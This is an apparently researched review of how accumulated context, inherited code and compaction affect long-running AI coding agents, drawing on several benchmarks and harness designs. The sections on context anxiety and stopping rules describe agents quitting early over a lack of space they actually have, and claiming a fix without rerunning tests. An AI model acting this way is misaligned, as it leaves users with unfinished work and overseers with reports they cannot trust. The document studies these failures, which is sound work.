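| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |

As Chroma notes, a longer GraphWalks input contains a larger network, which makes the problem harder, so these falls don't measure context degradation alone. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens on an easier GraphWalks task, which asks only for the points that lead directly to a given point. A model can therefore answer a simple question almost perfectly with a context of that size.

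Chroma found that models become less reliable at finding things as the input grows. On MRCR, this now applies only weakly to the best model, though it still held clearly for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model earlier in 2026. Du and colleagues showed that a model can recite text perfectly and still reason badly with it, so a high retrieval score such as GPT-6 Astra's doesn't contradict their finding. Testing whether their finding holds for current models would require repeating the experiment on them, keeping the problem the same and adding hundreds of thousands of tokens of filler.

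### Planted text and an agent's own context

In all these experiments, the experimenter chose the extra text. A coding agent fills most of its context through its own actions, which could make the harm from longer input smaller or larger. Much of what an agent gathers is useful, because it selects files for their relevance to the task. It can also search again when an answer is uncertain, which a model answering a single prompt can't do.

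On the other hand, the near copies that build up in an agent's context resemble Chroma's distractors. Zheng and colleagues found that 26% of the file reads by an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 (834 of 3,207) were of files it had already read. Agents sometimes tried to replace text that an earlier edit had removed, and then needed further turns to recover. Coding is also more demanding than finding one sentence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of an agent that has to connect a definition in one file with its use in another, a test failure from a third, and a restriction the user stated at the start. A model that can retrieve a single fact from 128,000 tokens may have a much shorter effective context length for such a change.

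*LOCA-bench* (2026) comes closer to an agent's real situation. It keeps the task the same but enlarges the agent's environment, so the agent collects the additional text itself through tool calls. This reduces experimental control somewhat, because a larger environment can also require more searching and so more steps that could fail. The amount of text also varies with the mistakes the agent makes while collecting it. Researchers have to alter the agent's history directly to measure the effect of those mistakes.

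## Experiments that change what the agent has already done

An agent that starts on its third bug in the same project inherits the code it changed while working on the first two and the conversation from that work. Either could make the third bug harder to fix. Experiments with planted text can't separate the two effects, so other researchers have given agents several tasks in a row and altered what they inherit by repairing the code, clearing the conversation or putting errors into the record of earlier answers.

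### Inherited code and inherited conversation

Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, assembled 100 chains from 304 real bugs in 54 Python projects. A chain is a series of bugs, nearly always three, that the developers of one project fixed one after another in overlapping parts of the code. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, worked through the chains in three modes:

- *Correct code.* Before each bug, the experimenters install the developers' own fixes for all the earlier bugs. A new agent then starts with an empty conversation.
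- *Own code.* A new agent again starts with an empty conversation, but the code contains whatever the agent changed while working on the earlier bugs.
- *Own code and conversation.* The agent keeps both its changes and the full exchange that produced them.

Comparing the first two modes shows how much inheriting imperfect code hurts performance, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the conversation. Jin and colleagues ran all three modes with three versions of the same harness. One kept the full history, one summarised older messages, and one delegated reading and editing files to separate sub-agents. The table shows the share of bugs fixed, averaged over the seven models.

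| Harness | Correct code | Own code | Own code and conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 61.3% | 40.8% | 39.5% |
| Summaries | 62.4% | 37.6% | 38.6% |
| Sub-agents | 53.2% | 31.2% | 32.7% |
| Average | 58.9% | 36.5% | 36.9% |

On average, agents did 22 percentage points worse when they inherited their own code than when they inherited correct code, and the drop appeared in all 21 combinations of model and harness. The conversation made almost no difference on average.

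The first row is the best test of context degradation, because only that harness left the whole conversation in the context. The conversation lowered the success rate there by 1.3 points. With about 2,100 attempts in each mode, a rough calculation that treats the attempts as independent puts the true effect between a loss of 4 points and a gain of 2. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell the most, by 5.5 points, and its context window was the smallest of the seven, at 200,000 tokens. GPT-5.5 lost 1.6 points with the full history but gained 7 to 8 points in the other two harnesses, so its work on earlier bugs seems to have helped it there.

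GPT-5.5's results by bug position confirm that the code is the main problem. On the first bug in a chain, where there is nothing to inherit, it did about equally well in every mode. When it worked from correct code, its score rose from 61.2% on the first bug to 75.9% on the third, so the later bugs weren't harder in themselves. Its score fell from 62.5% to 28.2% when it worked from its own code.

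Jin and colleagues also examined individual failures in the full-history harness. Agents working on their own code failed 663 times on second and third bugs, and in 318 of those cases the same model had fixed the same bug when it started from correct code. Agents' results vary between runs, so some of the 318 are probably due to chance. In 40% of the 318, the agent's new edit broke something that had worked before. In another 34% it produced no usable change, and in the rest it left the bug in place.

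The earlier fault was usually an omission. Among failures traced to a single shared file, incomplete edits outnumbered excessive ones by about nine to one. In one chain from MONAI, a medical imaging library, the developers' fix for an early bug changed five files. The agent edited only the two named in the issue report, and a test for a later bug failed even though the agent had edited the right file correctly for that bug.

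That example also shows a weakness in the benchmark. If the issue report never mentioned the other three files, a competent developer could have stopped at the same point. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later tests depend on requirements that nobody could have inferred from the earlier reports. Part of the 22-point loss therefore comes from differences between what the issue reports asked for and what the developers did, rather than from damage by the agent. The correct-code mode also adds the developers' tests for the earlier bugs to the project, which may help an agent understand the code.

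### Milestones in one continuous run

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests sequences longer than three bugs, giving agents between 9 and 23 milestones in a row on each of seven open-source projects, 98 in total. Each milestone is a coherent group of changes from the project's real history, with a written specification that averages 1,348 words. A milestone becomes available once the agent has submitted the ones it depends on. In the continuous setting the agent keeps working on its own code, while in the separate setting every milestone starts from the developers' code.

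Agents scored over 80% on separate milestones, but the best score in a continuous run was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on the machine learning library scikit-learn fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

These scores aren't the share of milestones completed. They combine two measures:

recall = required tests that now pass / all required tests

precision = (required tests that now pass + 1) / (required tests that now pass + working tests broken + 1)

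The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. An average milestone has about 17 required tests and more than 6,000 tests that already pass and should keep passing. If an agent makes all 17 required tests pass but breaks 40 others, its recall is 100%, its precision is 31% and its score is 47%. One faulty change to a widely used function can break far more than 40 tests and, if the agent never repairs it, can lower the scores of many later milestones. On a stricter measure, the percentage of milestones in which every test passes, Gemini 3 Pro had the best continuous result, 13.37%.

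The fall from 80% to 38% mixes several effects. The continuous run carries over both code and conversation, except for the text that the harness summarises or removes. As Peng and colleagues point out, the separate scores also have to be combined along the chain of dependencies before they can predict the result of the continuous run. If each milestone had an 80% success rate, compounding errors alone would lower the rate to 33% for a milestone that depends on four earlier ones.

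The score's two components, recall and precision, are more informative than the total. Cumulative recall rose almost linearly for the stronger models, so they added new features at a fairly steady rate. Precision levelled off for every model because broken tests accumulated faster than the agents repaired them. If a crowded context had made the agents less capable in general, they should also have become worse at building new features. However, these runs test that only mildly, because Claude Code regularly compacted the context.

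Deng and colleagues found that in the first half of a continuous run, agents needed up to 17% fewer turns per milestone than when they did the same milestones separately, apparently because they already knew the code. Later in the run, their effort rose again as they spent more turns on debugging. Agents also searched and read more just after each major compaction, which suggests that they had lost useful text.

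### Code quality without the conversation

An agent can pass all its tests and still leave code that is hard to extend. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) measured this on 36 programs that agents built from scratch and then extended, with 196 checkpoints in total. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic corrections, and finally three more languages. An agent that writes its first version for Python alone has to rework it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

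At each checkpoint a new agent receives only the latest specification and the existing code. No conversation carries over, so the growing transcript can't cause any decline between checkpoints. (The agent does read the old code into its new context.)

Orlanski and colleagues used two measures of quality. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. *Structural erosion* measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. It relies on *cyclomatic complexity*, the number of independent paths through a function, which goes up with each added condition or loop. Each function gets a weight:

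weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of total weight in functions with complexity above 10. For example, a program with one 100-line function of complexity 20 and ten 16-line functions of complexity 5 has an erosion of 200 / (200 + 200), or 50%.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, because the agent gave each of seven options its own nearly identical pair of branches instead of writing one shared helper.

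For comparison, the study measured 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the projects, while verbosity averaged 0.44 in the agents' code and 0.19 in the projects. Erosion rose by 0.026 per checkpoint for agents and by a median of 0.005 between sampled commits in the projects. Some of this fivefold difference comes from the size of the steps, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a young program, whereas a commit may change a few lines of a mature one. The averages are therefore a fairer comparison than the rates.

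Correctness fell too, with agents passing all the core tests at 64.6% of first checkpoints but only 35.5% of final ones. The messy code may not be the cause, because the later requirements may have been harder and no agent started a later checkpoint from clean code for comparison. One of the study's experiments also counts against blaming the messy code. When the instructions listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The instructions made the code much tidier at the start but mostly didn't slow its decline.

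Newer models have barely improved on these results. On the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* page, GPT-6 Astra passed every test at 16.33% of checkpoints, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each did so at 14.29%. The best score in the original study was 14.8%.

Dex Horthy, whose company HumanLayer sells tools for supervising coding agents, suggests in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Still Thinks Long-Running Coding Agents Stink* that agents imitate the existing code they read, so one poor decision becomes the pattern for the next. HumanLayer let agents work with little supervision for three or four months, then abandoned the 30,000 to 40,000 lines of code they produced. This is the experience of one company with a product to sell, but a much simpler experiment shows that models can imitate their own mistakes.

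### Errors planted in the history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a task that required no planning. Each model received a list of 100 common words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn it was given one word and had to look up the number and add it to a running total, without reasoning first. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly, but within 15 turns even the best of the initial group, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

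Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Either the longer context or the mistakes in it could have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied only the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake didn't automatically produce a new one.

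The models made more mistakes at turn 100 the more errors the history contained. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue the patterns in a text, so a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more probable.

Length alone reduced accuracy, but mainly in smaller models, which were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the whole history was correct. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but all three still got worse when the history contained errors. A hundred turns of this task probably amount to only a few thousand tokens, however, so the result is weak evidence about contexts of several hundred thousand tokens.

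Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering didn't show this effect. At turn 100, they were as accurate with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. That training may have made them aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Their earlier reasoning was also absent from the context, and they didn't refer back to their previous answers in new turns. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect. Neither did instructions to recheck the total at every turn, which helped some models early on but used up their context sooner.

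Today's leading coding agents use reasoning models, so they may be largely immune to this simple kind of self-conditioning. But a coding agent can't ignore its previous answers as easily, because they are part of the program. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. For example, one agent kept rewording a failed search. They describe such judgements as subjective, and none of the benchmarks involves maintaining a codebase.

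### Step count against context length

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, draws the most sweeping conclusion of these studies, that the number of steps makes agents fail and the length of the context doesn't. The study covers nine models and 10,664 trajectories. In three of its four tasks, the model follows a series of instructions and reports the result: it keeps account balances, tracks the value of a variable, or edits a short string. Mittal ran the same instances of these tasks in three regimes:

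- *Natural.* The model gets one instruction per turn and sees the whole conversation.
- *Compressed.* The model gets the same instructions over the same number of turns, but sees only recent messages and a record of the current state.
- *Padded.* The model gets all the instructions in a single turn.

As the number of steps rose from 2 to 32, each doubling cut the odds of success by about 36% in the natural regime, 50% in the compressed one and 33% in the padded one. The natural regime had the highest success rate at every length. Since a shorter context made the decline steeper, Mittal concludes that context length isn't the cause.

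The conclusion doesn't follow, because the compressed regime removes information as well as text. Mittal attributes the poor results to the model losing the support of its earlier reasoning. An agent that does worse without that reasoning may still be hampered by irrelevant text. Testing this would require adding text while keeping the number of steps the same, which none of the regimes does. Even the padded regime adds no filler, despite its name. The contexts were also short, since 32 brief instructions and replies probably come to a few thousand tokens at most.

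The models tested further limit the conclusion. They include Llama 3.2 1B, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, all small and at least two years old. The largest, DeepSeek-V3, has 671 billion parameters but is also far behind the best current models.

In the fourth task, the agent uses a tool to follow a hidden chain of links, each of which reveals the next. Mittal's data from this task conflict with the idea that the number of steps alone explains the success rate. If each step carried the same risk of failure, the success rate for 16 links would be the square of the rate for 8.

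| Model | 8 links | 16 links, if the risk per step is constant | 16 links, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 76% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67% | 45% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 45% | 0% |

All three did worse than error compounding predicts, so something made the later steps harder. The cause could be the longer context, earlier mistakes, or models ceasing to follow the required format, which affected 21% of trajectories across the study and became more common in longer ones. The success rates in this task are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each comes from only 15 runs, but the gap for Qwen2.5-72B is too large to be chance.

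Mittal also uses an average reliability of 0.61 per step to project success rates for longer tasks, 42% for 8 steps and 24% for 100. Those figures can't come from the stated formula, since 0.61⁸ is about 2%. No single per-step reliability produces both figures, because 42% over 8 steps requires 0.897 and 24% over 100 steps requires 0.986.

Averaging could explain the discrepancy. If Mittal calculated a success rate for each combination of model and task and then took the mean, the reliable combinations would keep the average up long after the others had dropped to zero. For example, suppose 24% of the combinations never fail, 29% get each step right 94.4% of the time, and 47% get it right only 20% of the time. Their average reliability is 0.61.

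| Steps | Mittal's projection | 0.61 to the power of the steps | Average over the invented mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42% | 1.9% | 42% |
| 15 | 36% | 0.06% | 36% |
| 20 | 33% | 0.005% | 33% |
| 30 | 30% | under 0.0001% | 29% |
| 100 | 24% | practically zero | 24% |

The match is close, so the projections are probably averages of this kind, although Mittal presents them as the result of applying the formula to the mean. If so, they don't describe any actual agent. Practically all the success at 100 steps in the mixture comes from combinations in which the task is so easy that the model never fails, so the projections don't show how a typical agent would do on a long task.

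### The effect of length alone

In these experiments, a fuller context has only a small effect once inherited code and earlier errors are removed. The most direct estimate for coding agents is ChainSWE's loss of 1.3 points, though the true loss may be zero. The large models that Sinha and colleagues tested lost almost no performance over 100 turns when their history was correct.

Both results come from fairly short histories. ChainSWE's harness allows 100 turns per bug, so an agent starts the third bug with at most 200 earlier turns, and many attempts will have ended sooner. The conversation can also help the agent by recording where things are in the code and what it has already tried, which could offset a real loss from the conversation's length. Tests by Chroma and by Du and colleagues, which added deliberately useless text, found larger losses, though mostly in older models.

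ChainSWE's comparison has another gap. It measures the effect of the conversation only in code that the agent has already damaged, where many of the later bugs had become very hard to fix with or without a long context. The missing test is correct code combined with a long conversation:

| | Empty conversation | Conversation kept |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 61.3% | not tested |
| Agent's own code | 40.8% | 39.5% |

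Filling that cell isn't straightforward, because the conversation would describe edits that the code no longer contains. Researchers could avoid the mismatch by keeping only runs in which the agent had fixed the earlier bugs correctly, or by giving the agent a long conversation about an unrelated project.

In ChainSWE, clearing the conversation between bugs while leaving the code as it was raised the agents' success rate by about one percentage point. Correcting the code as well raised it by another 20 points.

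## Experiments that shorten or clear the context

If a full context makes an agent work worse, removing text from it should help. Harnesses remove text on long runs to cut costs and stay within the window, so researchers can run the same agent on the same tasks with and without removal. The results need careful interpretation because a harness can't predict which text the agent will need again and may remove some of it.

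### Four ways to remove text

*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, an NVIDIA study by Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), describes the usual procedure for *compaction*. When the context fills to a set threshold, 80% in the study's experiments, the harness has the model summarise the history. The next call contains the original instructions, the summary and the ten most recent events word for word. The agent loses whatever the summary omits, such as the exact wording of an error, and later summaries build on earlier ones.

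*Observation masking* hides old tool outputs and keeps everything the model itself wrote. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) replaced every tool output more than ten turns old with a short placeholder. This frees a lot of space, because tool outputs made up about 84% of the tokens in their agent's average turn. The agent can still see which files it opened and what it concluded, but it must reopen a file to see code that has been hidden. Anthropic introduced a commercial feature of this kind, context editing, in *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* (September 2025).

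*Sub-agents* keep text out of the main context from the start. The main agent writes an instruction, for example to find where the program checks passwords, and the harness starts a second agent with an empty context. The second agent may read 20 files, but only its report goes back to the main agent, which then works from a description of code it hasn't seen. In ChainSWE, the harness that used sub-agents fixed fewer bugs than the one that kept the full history. *LOCA-bench* describes a related method, in which the model writes a short program that calls several tools and returns only the final result.

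In a *context reset*, the old agent writes a handover covering the state of the work and the next steps, and a new agent starts with that handover but none of the earlier conversation. Anthropic notes that this works only if the handover contains enough for the new agent to continue the work, and that resets add complexity, token use and delay.

The table applies these methods to the invented 150-turn run (2,000 tokens of tool output and 500 of model text per turn).

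| Method | Tokens in the context after 150 turns |
|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 375,000 |
| Masking all but the last 10 outputs | 95,000, plus placeholders |
| Compacting 21 turns at a time and keeping the last 10 | 60,000, plus the summary |
| Sub-agents that turn each output into a 200-token report | 105,000 |
| One reset, at turn 100 | 125,000, plus the handover |

By turn 150 the harness in the third row has compacted six times, so a detail from turn 5 survives only if all six summaries include it. Anthropic warns that irreversible choices about what to keep can cause failures, because it is hard to know which tokens later turns will need. Storing the full record elsewhere makes the loss reversible, but the agent still has to notice that something is missing.

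### Masking and summaries against the full history

Lindenbauer and colleagues compared masking, summarizing and keeping the full history on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with up to 250 turns per run. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 23.0 | 24.6 | 24.8 |
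| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4 | 54.8 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 | 35.6 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4 | 36.4 | 31.4 |

Masking did as well as summaries in four rows and beat them by five points in the last. In most rows, both methods cut the cost by more than half. Each figure has a margin of error of three to four points. The results differed clearly from those with the full history only in the last row, where removing text lowered the score. Lindenbauer and colleagues take the small gains in the middle rows as a sign that extra context does harm beyond some point, but those gains are well within the margin of error.

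Summaries made some runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning, for example, averaged 52 turns with summaries, 44 with masking and 50 with the full history. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that a summary hides signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to give up. The masking window also needs tuning. When they used the same ten-turn window in another harness, OpenHands, performance dropped sharply. Masking matched summaries again only after they tuned the window. OpenHands keeps failed attempts in the history, so less of the text in its last ten turns is useful.

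Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *StateTape*, ran a similar comparison with six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 sol, on three benchmarks whose tasks need many edits. They also tested their own system, StateTape, which updates the context after every edit. Averaged over the six models, the percentages solved were:

| Benchmark | Unmodified agent | Masking | Summaries | StateTape |
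|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-EVO | 48.6 | 50.0 | 49.7 | 53.5 |
| SlopCodeBench | 7.1 | 7.7 | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 59.0 | 61.0 | 59.8 | 62.2 |

Masking did better than the unmodified agent in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark and tied in the other two. The gains are small, and a single SWE-EVO task is worth 2.1 points. The 18 results aren't independent, since all six models worked on the same tasks. Even so, such consistent gains are some evidence that old tool output slightly harms recent agents.

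### Readings that an edit makes out of date

Old output can do harm by being wrong as well as by being long. In Yu and colleagues' example, an agent reads a function called load_config, which uses a second function, read_json, to load a program's settings. The agent then rewrites load_config to use a different file format and to raise an error when a setting is missing. Its context still contains the old version of load_config, which is no longer in the file. The context also contains a copy of read_json, which is accurate but useless because nothing calls that function any more. A third function, start_server, now has to handle the new error, but the agent has never read it.

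To measure how common this is, Yu and colleagues examined 403 moments when Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, was about to edit a file. On average, 73.4% of the tokens in its context were useless for the rest of the task, and most of those were out of date (about 53% of the whole context). The context was also missing 58.5% of the tokens the agent needed. The contexts were short, growing from 5,900 tokens before the first edit to 28,600 after the thirtieth, so this problem doesn't require a nearly full window.

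StateTape keeps a map of the project's functions and the calls between them. After each edit, it uses the map to find earlier readings that the edit may have made outdated. A small second model then updates or removes those readings, drops other text that the task no longer needs, and adds code that the next edit is likely to need. A shorter context alone therefore can't explain StateTape's higher scores. A reduced version without the second model dealt only with readings affected by an edit and left other old text in place. With Claude Sonnet 5, this version still gained an average of 2.9 points over the unmodified agent, compared with 4.9 for the full system. Correcting the text seems to account for much of the benefit.

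The CORVUS system of Zheng and colleagues keeps only one copy of each file in the context and refreshes it before every step. This shortened final prompts by 15% to 32%, but success rates stayed about the same. In *Turning Interaction History into Execution State*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) left the history in place and added a short list showing which earlier readings were still current. Their software also intercepted commands that would only repeat earlier work. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 mini's success rate rose from 56.2% to 64.2% and MiniMax M2.5's from 75.8% to 81.0%. Most of the gain came from intercepting commands, which also keeps duplicate text out of the context, so the shorter context may have contributed. Even so, the gains were larger than any that masking or summaries produced in the two comparisons above.

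### Running out of room

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested the effect of shortening tool outputs at three context window sizes, using a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In the control runs, the model received the full transcript, and the run stopped when the window was full, even if the code was unfinished. In the treatment runs, the harness began shortening older outputs once the context was half full. It left the four newest outputs whole and kept only the beginning and end of the others. It also prompted the model to change its approach when it repeated a failing command, and it corrected or blocked some predictable command errors.

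| Window (tokens) | Tasks solved, control | Tasks solved, treatment | Change in share of target tests fixed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 | +21.1 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 | +6.4 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 | −0.3 |

The large gain at 20,480 tokens mostly reflects a lack of space in the control runs, which often hit the limit while the treatment runs continued. As a result, treatment runs took 6,517 turns in total and control runs took 3,280. An agent that has to stop halfway through a repair will fail even if it reads its context perfectly. The control is also weak because most commercial harnesses would compact the context at the limit instead of stopping.

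With a 262,144-token window, fewer than 1% of the runs hit the limit, and the treatment made no difference to the number of tasks solved. This is little evidence against context degradation because the two groups saw nearly the same amount of text. Under the half-full rule, shortening starts at about 131,000 tokens, and the treatment reduced the text per turn by only 7.2%. The result was similar on SWE-bench Pro at this window, where the control group solved 101 tasks and the treatment group solved 99. On FeatureBench, the share of target tests fixed rose from 23.9% to 30.7%, but both groups solved only 5 of the 183 tasks. The FeatureBench comparison also paired an earlier version of the treatment with a later control.

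Lewis warns that the campaigns at the three window sizes ran one after another, so differences between the rows may partly come from other changes made in between. Comparisons within each row are safer, although each task had only one run per group. These comparisons measure the combined effect of shortening, loop detection and command fixes, which Lewis didn't test separately.

### What summaries lose

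Shortening an agent's context can hurt its performance even when it can look up what was removed. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks in simulated apps through their programming interfaces. The apps keep their data, so an agent that has lost an earlier result can request it again. The model MiniMax-M3 still solved fewer tasks as its context limit shrank. At limits of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens, summaries did no better than deleting the oldest messages. Summaries helped only at the tightest limit, where the agent solved 72.8% of tasks with them and 42.2% with deletion.

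To see what went wrong, Min and colleagues restored the same saved state many times and let the agent continue with either the original recent history or the new summary. After a summary, the agent's first action failed about 11 more times per 100, and the agent then repeated more of its earlier calls. In a separate test, they sampled the agent's next action at the final step of each run under different contexts. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the run in 44.6% of samples when it had a summary and in 66.6% when it had the full history. Their explanation is that a summary can list the right facts without making clear how far the agent has got.

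They then improved the instructions for writing summaries without changing either model. At each of 12 compaction points, they generated three summaries and identified the ones that led to the most and the fewest failed or repeated actions. A model used these pairs to rewrite the instructions. The table shows success rates on 168 new tasks, with two runs per task and shortened contexts limited to 4,096 tokens.

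| Context | MiniMax-M3 | Kimi-K2.7-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85.7% | 82.7% |
| Oldest messages deleted | 63.7% | 58.3% |
| Summaries, existing instructions (OpenClaw) | 71.4% | 46.1% |
| Summaries, improved instructions | 77.1% | 84.5% |

Better instructions raised Kimi's score by 38 points at the same context limit. Kimi then did slightly better than it had with the full history, but the difference is about 6 of 336 runs and could easily be chance. If Min and colleagues had stopped at the third row, shortening the context would have seemed to hurt this model badly.

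Letting the model choose what to summarise can have a similar effect. Devoto and colleagues gave four models a command for replacing any part of their history with a summary, and stored the originals so that the models could retrieve them. On 90 questions about US government finances, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 56% when it managed its own context and 21% when the harness managed it. The advantage shrank as the limit rose.

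### Context anxiety

Some agents stop early because they expect to run out of context, a behaviour known as *context anxiety*. The term came from Cognition, which rebuilt its coding agent Devin around Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (Kellogg, 2025) summarises Cognition's findings at the time, which were that the model was aware of the length of its own context and summarised aggressively near the end. *The model that learned to worry* (fischerafael) reports that the model also rushed its work and consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left. As part of its fix, Cognition enabled a context window of one million tokens.

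Engineers at Anthropic had the same problem with Sonnet 4.5 in their own harness. Compaction didn't solve it, so they added context resets. With Claude Opus 4.5 the problem largely went away, and they removed the resets, which Anthropic says had become "dead weight". The newer harness ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic gives no failure rates for either model, so this evidence is engineering experience rather than a measured comparison.

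*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) was the first systematic study of context anxiety. It tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which moving a stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Although all the puzzles fitted within the models' limits, the models sometimes gave up and cited a lack of space. These cases made up 73.4% of failures for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66.3% for DeepSeek R1, but only 10.7% for Sonnet 4.5, the model that made the term well known. A puzzle set in a single prompt may not trigger the behaviour that Cognition and Anthropic saw in long agent runs.

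Models that expressed this worry overestimated the tokens they had used by about 24%, while the others underestimated by 19%. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that poor estimates cause the behaviour, but they asked for the estimates after the model had finished, so giving up could have influenced the estimates instead. Their training experiment is more persuasive. When they trained a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions that contained no such worries, its rate of context anxiety on five-disk puzzles fell from 28% to 12%, so the behaviour depends at least partly on training.

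A test on a more recent model suggests that the tendency to finish early near the context limit hasn't disappeared. Devoto and colleagues warned agents when they neared a 64,000-token limit. GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly responded by compacting their context, but Claude Opus 5.5 mostly gave its final answer. The agents were answering questions from documents rather than coding, and an early answer can be right if the agent has already found the evidence. Still, at small limits, Opus 5.5 scored lower when it managed its own context than when the harness did.

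Devoto and colleagues use "context anxiety" differently, to mean compacting while plenty of space remains. They normally told models to wait until the context was 85% full. Without that instruction, and with a limit of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3 typically first compacted at 29% and Opus 5.5 at 16%. With limits of 128,000 tokens or more, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower than with harness-driven compaction, while Opus 5.5 showed no comparable loss.

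Context anxiety causes failures on long tasks, but it depends on how much room the model believes it has. With the same 150,000 tokens of context, a model might finish early in a 200,000-token window but keep working in a million-token window. Context anxiety is therefore poor evidence that the text itself makes a model less capable.

### Why a failed shortening doesn't refute context degradation

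Removing text has at least two effects. It should help the agent by eliminating distracting or misleading text and hurt it by eliminating useful text. An experiment measures only the sum of these effects, so if masking leaves the success rate unchanged, both could be zero, or each could be five points and cancel the other. Kimi's results on AppWorld show that the loss from a bad summary can be large enough to hide almost any benefit. Mittal's compressed regime also combines the two effects, since it removed the agent's earlier reasoning along with the rest of the text.

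Better results after shortening the context don't prove context degradation. Lewis's agents did better in a small window largely because they could keep working, and Wang and colleagues raised success rates without cutting the history. The clearest support for degradation comes from the small, consistent gains from masking on newer models, but these may come from removing outdated text. The experiments suggest that accumulated text does modest harm, but they don't establish that its length is the cause.

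A sharper test would remove only text that is still correct but no longer needed. Such text makes up about a fifth of Claude Code's context when it is about to edit a file, according to Yu and colleagues' labels. If removing it raised the success rate, the amount of text would probably have been causing some of the failures. In a second set of runs, researchers could measure the harm from wrong text by replacing each out-of-date reading with a current one of about the same length.

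## Why agents stop without an outside check

Clearing the context doesn't help if an agent stops with the work half done. Whether the harness accepts unfinished work depends on its stopping rule. In the main coding agents, that rule is based on the form of the model's reply, not the state of the code.

### The stopping rule

Anthropic's Agent SDK lets developers build Claude Code's loop into their own programs. When Claude replies without a tool call, the loop ends and the SDK returns a result labelled `success`, which Anthropic's documentation defines as "Claude finished the task normally". Other labels cover errors and limits on turns or spending, though neither limit applies by default. `success` therefore means only that the model stopped without an error or hitting a limit. An agent that edited auth.ts, never reran the tests and wrote that the bug was fixed would still get that label.

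OpenAI's Codex follows the same rule, and Bolin notes that the closing message may be a report or a follow-up question. In Bolin's example, the agent ends its run by reporting that it has added a diagram to the project's documentation. The user then checks the diagram and replies that it is missing the bike shed.

Mini-SWE-agent, a small harness that researchers use for SWE-bench, requires the agent to submit its work explicitly. According to *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025), every reply must contain exactly one command. If the format is wrong, the harness returns an error message and the loop continues. To finish, the agent runs a command whose output starts with a fixed phrase. In a benchmark setup that EvalScope describes, the agent prints its code changes after the phrase. The agent can't end the run by accident, but the phrase is no better evidence that the task is complete than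 an ordinary final message.

The rule in Claude Code and Codex comes to a few lines of pseudocode:

```
context = instructions + tools + request
repeat:
    reply = model(context)
    if reply contains no tool call:
        # an outside check could go here
        stop and return reply
    output = run(reply.tool_call)
    context = context + reply + output
```

In mini-SWE-agent, the test for stopping comes after the command has run, and a check could go there instead. Either way, the harness would need only a few more lines to run the check, add the reason for any failure to the context and call the model again, but deciding what to check is hard.

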